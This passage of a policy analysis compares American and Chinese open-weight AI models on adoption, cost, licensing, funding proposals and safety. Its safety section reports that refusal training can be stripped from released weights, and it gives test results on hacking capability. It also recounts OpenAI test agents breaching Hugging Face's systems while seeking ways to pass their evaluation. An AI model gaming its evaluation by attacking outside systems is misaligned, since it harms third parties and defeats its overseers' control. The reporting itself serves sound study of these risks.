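The difference probably comes from how much a company builds around each model. DoorDash's internal code-review system sends difficult tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, according to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*. To drop Kimi from this system, DoorDash would mainly have to send the simpler tasks to another model and check that the reviews were still good.

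A fine-tuned model takes more work to replace, because a company can't transfer its changes from one model's weights to another's. It has to fine-tune a new base model, using the same examples if it kept them, and test the result from scratch. An agent adds further steps, because its builders have worded the instructions to suit one model's behavior, written software around that model's way of calling tools, and set limits after seeing its mistakes. A company that buys a product with the model built in may not know it has anything to replace.

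Dependence therefore grows with the work users put into a model family, which download and token counts don't measure. A company that sends a billion tokens a day to Kimi through a router may be able to switch models in an afternoon. A hospital that has spent a year adapting a small Qwen model to its records may process far less text but find it much harder to switch.

Anysphere is among the companies that would find it harder to switch models, yet it may replace Kimi as the base of its coding model. Few companies have a substitute as readily available as its owner's Grok models. But if a company that made a Chinese base model central to its main product can consider switching, the comparison with Huawei exaggerates how permanent the choice is. The comparison is more accurate for agencies and small firms that keep no training examples, have no tests of their own and rely on outside suppliers.

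### What Beijing wants from open models

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The State Council's statement is policy, but the researchers are offering an academic interpretation, which is weaker evidence of what the government intends. They do seem to have understood the economics, since low prices spread a model but the tools and habits that form around it keep its users.

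Other evidence suggests that openness began as a business tactic. According to Graham and Xu, Moonshot opened its later models because its first, which was closed, attracted so few users. Jeffrey Ding, who studies the US–China AI competition at George Washington University, told the New York Times that Chinese companies chose openness to gain an advantage as challengers and ultimately want revenue. Samm Sacks, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, described an unresolved debate in China over the benefits of having Chinese technology used worldwide. The government wants its companies to win abroad but also to keep the gains at home.

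Parts of the Chinese government also take different positions on open source. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged it without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body is drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. The export draft came three months after Xi's speech.

Xi gave the speech in Shanghai the day after China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. China had proposed the body a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are broad,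 such as cooperating on AI and making it safe and fair, and do not mention open weights. Xi called the organisation an answer to the Global South and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars.

Homeland Security News Wire observes that an institution that can spread a resource "can also meter it". For now the World AI Cooperation Organisation has no published power to do so, and its value to China is diplomatic. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing of its founding agreement and praised China's work on open models as useful experience for the world, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). China would probably lose much of the goodwill it earned by giving models away if it began withholding them.

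### What other governments want

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres also said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Many governments would apply this to both Washington and Beijing. Chatham House criticises the AI Action Plan's proposal to export American chips, models, software and standards as a single package, because it would tie partners to American suppliers much as Microsoft Office did. It says Chinese open models are an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider for countries worried about their sovereignty.

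American open models could serve the same purpose with less diplomatic trouble. Chatham House suggests that Britain could build its own AI industry on them without upsetting its closest allies. Weights alone would not make such a country independent, though, because it also needs computers to run them. By Chatham House's figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The EU's planned large centres and France's own would together supply perhaps 2% of global computing power once they open in 2027.

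Relying on China carries its own risk. Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models now face uncertainty over future releases and over running the models outside China, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Japan and Singapore face the same problem whenever they plan new versions of publicly supported models that are built on Chinese ones. All three countries would gain from a strong American alternative even if they kept using Chinese models, because neither supplier could then threaten them effectively. That is a good reason for other countries to welcome American open models, but it implies that the United States would gain little control over those countries.

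### What Llama did for the United States

The United States was the leading supplier of open models until 2025, so its experience is a test of the claim that supplying them gives a country influence. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help process intelligence and answer questions about operations. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had acted without authorisation, but it could not take the model back.

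The harm in this case was probably small. The model was old by then, the set of records was modest, and the researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. But Llama gave Washington no influence over the people who built ChatBIT, because they needed no updates, support or permission from an American company.

Llama's popularity did not last. Many researchers moved to Qwen, and in 2025 Meta lost its whole share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, although customers there switch more easily than most. Llama had the network of developers, tools and derivatives that OpenAI says will keep users on American models, but its users still left for better and cheaper ones. The Chinese lead could be just as temporary, which supports the fourth premise but weakens the third.

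Open models do benefit the United States in another way, through the chips and cloud services that people need to run them. The Chinese analyst 孙 (2026), in *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争*, points out that Nvidia profits whichever models people run, and that data centres brought in about nine-tenths of its $216 billion revenue in the 2026 financial year. This benefit depends much more on open models being popular and American chips being the best way to run them than on who trained the models.

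Closed models give a government far more control than open ones do. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. A foreign company running gpt-oss on its own servers would have kept its access throughout. That protection is one of the best reasons for foreign buyers to choose an American open model, but the US government can offer it only by giving up the power to cut off their access.

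## Whether American open models can catch up, and who would pay

A foreign company that wants protection from Washington's export orders still needs an American open model good enough to replace a Chinese one. For most of 2026 it had few good options. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without the new models Meta and the American start-up Reflection announced in October, more than 20 Chinese open models would outrank the best Western one. The fourth premise holds that American releases can win users back from those Chinese models. That depends partly on how good the American models are and partly on whether anyone will keep paying to make them.

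### How the models compare

Lambert considers Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He places it above GLM-5.2, close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks it and Reflection's Beam have roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. But GLM-5.3 was already two months old and K3 three months old when Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights, so the next Chinese release could widen the gap again.

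Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The total determines how much memory a machine needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computing each token takes. At one byte per weight, the model fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, while Kimi K3 would need six.

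| Model | Total weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | Meta's own, with a revenue limit |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 120 billion | Nvidia's own |
| gpt-oss, larger version (OpenAI) | About 120 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, with a revenue limit |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Alibaba's own, with a revenue limit |

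The best American and Chinese open models now come with restrictive licences, so Meta has given up the advantage it could have had with a looser licence. The Muse Spark Open licence requires products to display "Built with Muse" and users to accept a policy on permitted uses. Its conditions also cover the model's outputs and derivatives, which leaves it unclear whether a company may safely train another model on those outputs. Financial Express put the licence's revenue limit at $20 million a year, but Lambert gives $20 million a month, so a host with $100 million in yearly revenue would need Meta's agreement only under the first figure. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms, and he notes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt.

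The difference is smaller among models that a company could run on a single server. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* compares three models of about the same size on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Nemotron scored 83.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 86.7 and gpt-oss 81.0. These are Nvidia's own figures, and Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen3.8.

Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra was the best American open model when it came out, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. It scored 47.7 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests, against 39.2 for Google's Gemma 4 and 33.3 for gpt-oss, but it ranked below the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also ran faster than open rivals of similar size, which can matter more than a few points to a business that rents chips by the hour. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab has so far competed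 among less capable models. Its open Inkling 2 Mini scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but the index's tests have changed since Nvidia's release, so the two scores are not comparable.

### What a task costs

The House committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. This overstates the difference for many buyers, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. A task that takes 200,000 tokens on a model priced at $0.50 per million costs ten cents, the same as if it took 20,000 tokens on a model priced at $5 per million.

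Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by measuring the average cost of a task in its index. The table gives figures that Artificial Analysis published in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (9 November 2026).

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | Closed | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 33 | $0.60 |
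| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | Open | 28 | $0.58 |

Muse Ember, an American closed model, therefore did better than two popular Chinese open ones for about a quarter of the price. It is weak on factual knowledge, and declined to answer 64% of the questions on one test. In July, three other American closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5, already cost no more per task than GLM-5.2.

These prices weaken the cost argument for an American open model. A company that picked DeepSeek only because it was cheap can now switch to Meta's paid service, but one that needs to keep its data on its own servers or retrain the model cannot, because Meta offers Muse Ember only through its own interface and coding tool. The seller of a closed model can also withdraw it or raise its price, whereas a company can keep running an open model it has downloaded. Muse Ember's low price may last only as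 long as Meta wants to gain customers.

### Whether an American release has displaced a Chinese model

Lambert's tracking gives some reason for optimism. He finds that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If this continues, an American model can win users without being the best in the world, as long as it is good enough, and he thinks Muse Spark Open is. Several companies that host Chinese models, including Together AI and Fireworks, offered it the day it came out, so their customers could easily try it.

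An American open model can become popular without drawing users away from Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss has been one of the most downloaded models of its size since its release in August 2025, but the Chinese lead in total downloads kept growing for at least seven months afterward. The totals cannot show how many gpt-oss users would otherwise have chosen Qwen.

A routing service could measure displacement directly. It could take the customers who sent the most text to Kimi in September and compare how much of that traffic had moved to Muse Spark Open by December with how much had moved to other new models. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Muse Spark Open had also been out for less than two months at the start of December, which is too little time for companies that would need to retrain a model or rebuild an agent before switching.

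Cursor is the most prominent American product that may stop using a Chinese base model, but it would probably switch to a model from its new owner rather than an open one. The best evidence that users of open models will switch at all is still Llama's loss of users to Qwen and DeepSeek. Users who left for a better Chinese model could return for a better American one, but to keep them, the American developer would have to keep up with every later Chinese release.

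### Why free weights are hard to fund

Suppose a developer spends $100 million to make an open model, customers use 100 trillion tokens of it in a year, and running it costs $1 per million tokens. The developer would have to charge $2 per million to recover its investment within the year. But any other company with servers can download the weights and profit by charging slightly more than $1, because it didn't pay for the training. Customers pay less, but the developer doesn't recover its investment and has no money for its next model.

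A closed developer doesn't face this problem, because nobody else can sell its model. That helps explain why closed models on OpenRouter cost six times as much on average as open ones in 2025.

A licence that requires hosts to share revenue can recover some of the money. If hosts in the example paid 30% of their revenue, the share Moonshot reportedly wants from the large American cloud companies, they would have to charge at least $1.43 to cover their computing. The developer would receive $43 million, less than half its investment, and the higher price would drive some customers to a model with freer terms. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta now all limit what large hosts can do without an agreement, which suggests they see the same problem.

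The companies that can best afford to give models away earn their money from something else. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing free weights therefore did not reduce its sales. That argument has weakened since Meta began selling access to Muse Ember and other closed models, because a good enough free model would now compete with them.

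Start-ups have no profitable business to draw on, so their investors have to believe that they will eventually sell something rivals can't copy. A few investors do believe this. Reflection had already raised $2 billion when Interconnects AI, in a survey of American open-model makers, listed the company's output as still to be determined. Other developers have struggled to raise that much, and Ai2's board chair has doubted that charity should provide it.

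The likely customers for American open models are also those least willing to pay. Slashdot reports that the heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have publicly praised Chinese models for reducing their companies' costs. Companies that left American suppliers to save money are unlikely to pay a new American supplier enough to finance its next model.

### Why Chinese models are cheap

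According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are "sustaining heavy losses" with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists "aggressive pricing" as one way Chinese systems spread and create dependence (CNAS (2026)).

State support can explain how a Chinese developer survives while giving its models away, but it explains less about the price an American customer pays. When an American company runs DeepSeek on its own servers, Beijing pays none of the computing bill, and the model is cheap because the company never had to pay for its training. Subsidies may lower prices on the developers' own services, but DeepSeek and Zhipu raised those prices sharply in 2026. The committees see the increases as China beginning to profit from dependence, but the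 two companies could also have raised prices because they were short of chips or money.

The Chinese state might also gain from cheap models in ways that don't show up in the developers' accounts. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that free models let Chinese factories, robot makers and laboratories adopt AI cheaply, and that their use produces specialised data that American developers of closed models could not easily replicate. If the commission is right, China may be willing to lose money on models for a long time, much as Nvidia can give away Nemotron to sell chips. The commission also credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that are now standard in the industry. Because the laboratories published many of these methods, American developers can copy them without matching China's subsidies.

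### The distillation allegations

American officials offer another explanation, that Chinese developers copied much of what their models can do from American models. American developers of closed models forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they buy. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had collected answers anyway, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

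The accusations of distillation have become more specific. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute reports that the National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation.

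The timing complicates the accusation about K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. A few weeks might be enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stage of training, but not to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Moonshot, which denies the accusation, could also have distilled earlier American models. Without its training records, outsiders cannot tell how much any distillation contributed to K3.

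Even if the accusations are all true, distillation explains only part of the Chinese position. It could explain why Chinese models are so close to the closed American models they learned from. It could also help explain why they are ahead of American open models, since an American start-up that obeys the closed companies' terms can't train on the same material. But it doesn't explain why anyone would choose a Chinese model over the American one it learned from. Airbnb and DoorDash wanted low prices and the freedom to change their models, and university groups wanted many sizes and base versions. Alibaba and the others chose to release their models in ways that met these needs, and American developers could have done the same.

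American developers also depend on Chinese models. According to the Manhattan Institute, some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on them.

### Programmes that would pay for American models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, would promote the use of qualifying American open models at home and abroad. According to Global Times, it would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill on 1 September 2026. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

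Neither measure would pay anyone to train a model. Promotion could help if businesses overlook good American models, but Lambert's figures suggest that businesses already find and favour them. Warnings might reduce the use of Chinese models in regulated industries. They would be more persuasive if the government also published results from the same tests of American open models.

The Energy Department has gone further by helping to make a model. Its Genesis Open Model Initiative aims to produce open models for fields such as biology, materials and fusion (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Outside organisations can contribute during windows that open about every three months. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the American start-up Arcee AI.

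The national laboratories will provide data, research software, records of past experiments, tests and expert reviewers. Arcee will use them to build simulated workplaces in which the model practises research tasks. In a typical task, the model might have an old Fortran program, a half-finished simulation and contradictory logs, and would have to decide what to run next. Few other developers have this material, and it could make the model unusually good at scientific computing.

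Under the terms in Arcee AI (2026), the company has to secure the computing power as well as train the model, so the government's contribution doesn't remove the main expense that keeps small American developers from competing. A model for simulation campaigns would also do little to attract the retailers and software companies that now use Qwen and Kimi.

The Energy Department has $293 million for research teams doing related work under the wider Genesis Mission, and has allocated $250 million of it to 278 teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The largest award is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. That $60 million would cover about four months of computing at the ATOM Project's scale of 10,000 chips.

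The House committees propose a larger national initiative combining public computing and shared tests with what they call "anchor demand" from federal agencies. According to Uren, they also suggest a competition modelled on the prize contests of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Federal purchases would give an American open model a dependable first customer. But if agencies bought the model through a cloud company, most of the money would go to that company for computing. The contract would need to direct a share to the developer to help fund the next model.

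An advance market commitment would avoid this by paying for the release itself. The buyer promises in advance to pay for a product that meets stated conditions, and owes nothing if nobody makes one. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. For open models, the government could promise a fixed payment to any American developer that releases, under a permissive licence, the weights of a model that scores above a certain level.

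The prize would have to be large. A developer that spent $175 million on a year of computing and gave itself a one-in-three chance of winning would need a prize of more than $525 million to expect a profit. The conditions would also be hard to write. A vaccine that works in 2009 still works in 2012, but a test score that looks ambitious in January may be ordinary by June. The government could therefore set the target relative to the best Chinese open model on the day of release. Developers could also train for the tests, so the government could base part of the prize on how many people use the model a year later, although download counts are easy to inflate.

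### Antitrust relief in return for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute has a proposal that would need little public money. The leading American laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including distillation, but competition law makes this risky because rivals that share information about customers or agree on whom to refuse could look like a cartel. The laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from liability when they cooperate for approved purposes. The Institute proposes giving this protection to laboratories that agree to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of each model's risks.

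A release schedule would let a company commit to American models because it would know when the next one was due. It would also draw on the laboratories with the strongest models, which now mostly keep even their old models closed. Those laboratories would bear the cost in lost sales.

That cost is also the main weakness, because the safe harbour is voluntary. A laboratory would accept only if it valued cooperation more than the sales it expected to lose, and would then prefer to publish the weakest model that qualified. The model's age matters a great deal, because the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026. Models released a year late would usually already be behind the Chinese ones.

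The Institute admits that a release has to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratory's intellectual property. It says the range of models that meet all three requirements is narrow. That range may shrink as Chinese models improve, because releases would have to be stronger to compete while the other two requirements stayed the same. Congress would have to stop the laboratories from using their protected meetings to agree on how little to release.

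### Licensed distillation

The committees' proposal to let American open-model developers train on closed models' answers would remove one advantage that Chinese developers allegedly gain illegally. A company without a strong model of its own can distil only from the models it has. Nvidia distilled Nemotron 3 Ultra this way in two rounds, and at the start of each it rebuilt the teacher models from the improved student. Such teachers start from the student's own level, while a better laboratory's model could teach the student things it can't yet do.

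OpenAI and Anthropic would object, fairly, that they would be subsidising their competitors. A licensing fee could compensate them, but it would have to cover the sales they might lose to a cheap model distilled from theirs. The proposal could also help Chinese developers, who could download the resulting American weights and distil from them as much as they liked, undetected and without fake accounts. It therefore fits poorly with the committees' other aim of penalising Chinese distillers, unless Congress cares more about which country's models people use than about how good the Chinese ones are.

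### Restrictions on Chinese models

The same committees want Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Such a ban would give American developers a protected market, but not necessarily for open models, since an agency that had to give up Qwen could buy a closed American service. A committee aide quoted by Slashdot worried that American companies now have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. Without a good American open model, a ban would leave only the expensive or restricted ones.

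A general ban would be much more disruptive. It would have to cover derivatives that nobody can easily identify, and a company like DoorDash might need months to replace a model in one system. It would also apply only to American users, while the argument concerns what developers build on worldwide. A bank in Singapore could still use Qwen. The US government already restricts exports to Zhipu, and this hasn't stopped people from downloading the company's GLM-5.3 model.

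CNAS (August 2026) wanted the government to gather better evidence about the risks and act directly against Chinese AI developers, rather than impose a ban or do nothing. The House Select Committee on China favours a similar approach through chips, backing bills that would require licences for advanced chip exports, tie export limits to China's own production and extend the controls to rented computing, according to its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*. Fewer chips could delay the next Kimi or Qwen and give American developers time to catch up, but would not affect the weights people already have.

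### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino will therefore lose the chairmanships from which they issued their report. A Democrat could still sponsor their proposals, since Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, also thinks closed models are not enough. But the House must vote to renew that committee, and 56 senators are not enough to overcome a filibuster.

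Funding for open models does not seem to be a priority for the incoming chairs. The subjects Lau and colleagues list from the chairs' statements include oversight of AI companies, data centres, surveillance and Nvidia's chip sales. Members who plan to investigate the AI companies may also be reluctant to protect them from antitrust law, which would make the Manhattan Institute's exchange harder to pass. The election result affects federal purchasing less, because President Trump's administration can change much of it without Congress.

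Chip restrictions have the best prospects. The outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, and his expected successor, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Commerce Department had already moved on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia lobbied for months in 2025 for permission to sell its H200 chips to China, though it says it has since halted those shipments. A permanent ban could keep Nvidia out of that market, and it is one of the few companies that pay for American open models out of their own profits.

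## Safety objections to open release and the safety case for American models

Every proposal for funding American open models, from prizes to antitrust relief, would put the weights of more capable models on the internet. The argument's fifth premise is that the gains would outweigh the risks. Critics doubt this because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. Simon Hedlin, by contrast, counts safety among the reasons to publish American models.

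### What a developer cannot undo

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, close an attacker's account or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. Copies keep working on unmonitored private machines.

The main safeguard that remains once a model's weights are released is its training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo most of that training. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, Zhipu's flagship model. Its refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another, while its general scientific ability hardly changed.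 Other developers published their own modified copies within days of the model's launch in August 2026.

Some users may not need to alter the model at all. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI got a less stark result on openly malicious hacking requests, but found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the biology result is evidence of weak safeguards but does not show how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

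Criminals do use Chinese models. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attacker may not have needed downloadable weights.

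### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones gives defenders time to prepare. If a developer offers banks and software companies early access to a powerful closed model, those companies can find and repair their weaknesses before attackers can download an open model that is just as good. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

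AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second was a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no staff or software trying to stop the attack.

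The lag varies with the measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in overall ability. AISI found it only five months behind on the short hacking tasks.

| Chinese open model | What the testers measured | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 | Digital Watch |
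| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 | Kumari |

Closed models made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would soon make a similar jump. At first they did not seem to. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity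 Gains* took results like this as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat.

GLM-5.3 weakened that reassurance. On the same Chrome benchmark, Anthropic found that the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open model had come close to matching it on one test. GLM-5.3 did worse on longer attacks. The Straits Times reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set.

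Attacks with open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

There is less public evidence on other dangers. On simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, Anthropic found that open models typically scored between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class ones, and were often capable enough to cause concern.

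### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. The assessor starts with a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write phishing emails, and estimates how much of this would happen without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make it worse and asks how hard it would be to strengthen the defences. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps. For instance, showing that a model gives dangerous biology advice does not measure marginal risk unless the researcher also checks what the same person could find with a search engine. The US Commerce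 Department adopted the concept in July 2024, when it recommended monitoring open models for dangerous capabilities instead of restricting them.

The answer depends on which models GLM-5.3 is compared with. Although it was four months behind the American models in CAISI's comparison, Kumari notes that some of those were available only to vetted users. Criminals can't use those models, and the filters on public closed models would block many of their requests. Among models that would do what a criminal asks, GLM-5.3 may have been more capable than any available before it.

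Now that GLM-5.3 is public, an American model with the same hacking ability would add little risk, but one that was clearly better at finding and exploiting software flaws would add more. This is a problem for anyone who wants American open models to outcompete Chinese ones, because the coding skill that attracts businesses is closely related to the skill that attackers want.

### Anthropic's position

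Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" in the July 2026 statement in which he denied seeking a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to that danger, because the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

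Open weights matter more to his second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open models from any country may carry more of this risk than closed ones. But he opposes banning American businesses from using them because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would shield American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the models.

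Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models to undergo mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He says that whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should be judged from the test results. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

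Anthropic would still benefit from rules that made open models harder to release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. That criticism would fit a ban on Chinese models better than Amodei's proposal. He opposed a ban, which would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and the tests he wants would apply to Anthropic's own models.

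### Whether open models help defenders

The Nvidia letter claims that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The best support for this claim is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its systems, which the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes in detail.

The attacking agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack, identify the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting real attack commands, and the closed models' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, the staff did not have to send the attackers' data, or the credentials it referred to, to an outside supplier. Hugging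 Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged what its models did in Hugging Face's network. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the agents were looking for ways to pass their evaluation. Keeping weights closed did not prevent the attack, although OpenAI could stop its agents once it identified them. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

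Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, where selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a company in the middle of an attack may not have such access, and even with it would have to send its stolen credentials to an outside supplier. Defenders therefore need at least one good open model. GLM-5.2 met that need well, and the security company Graphistry called it the first open model it had tested that it would recommend for top-level security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

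A single successful investigation cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that they help attackers more, and biology is his strongest example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. The imbalance is smaller in software, because a company can find a flaw with the same model an attacker would use to exploit it. But the company then has to repair every copy, while the attacker needs only one unrepaired copy.

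### Hedlin's case

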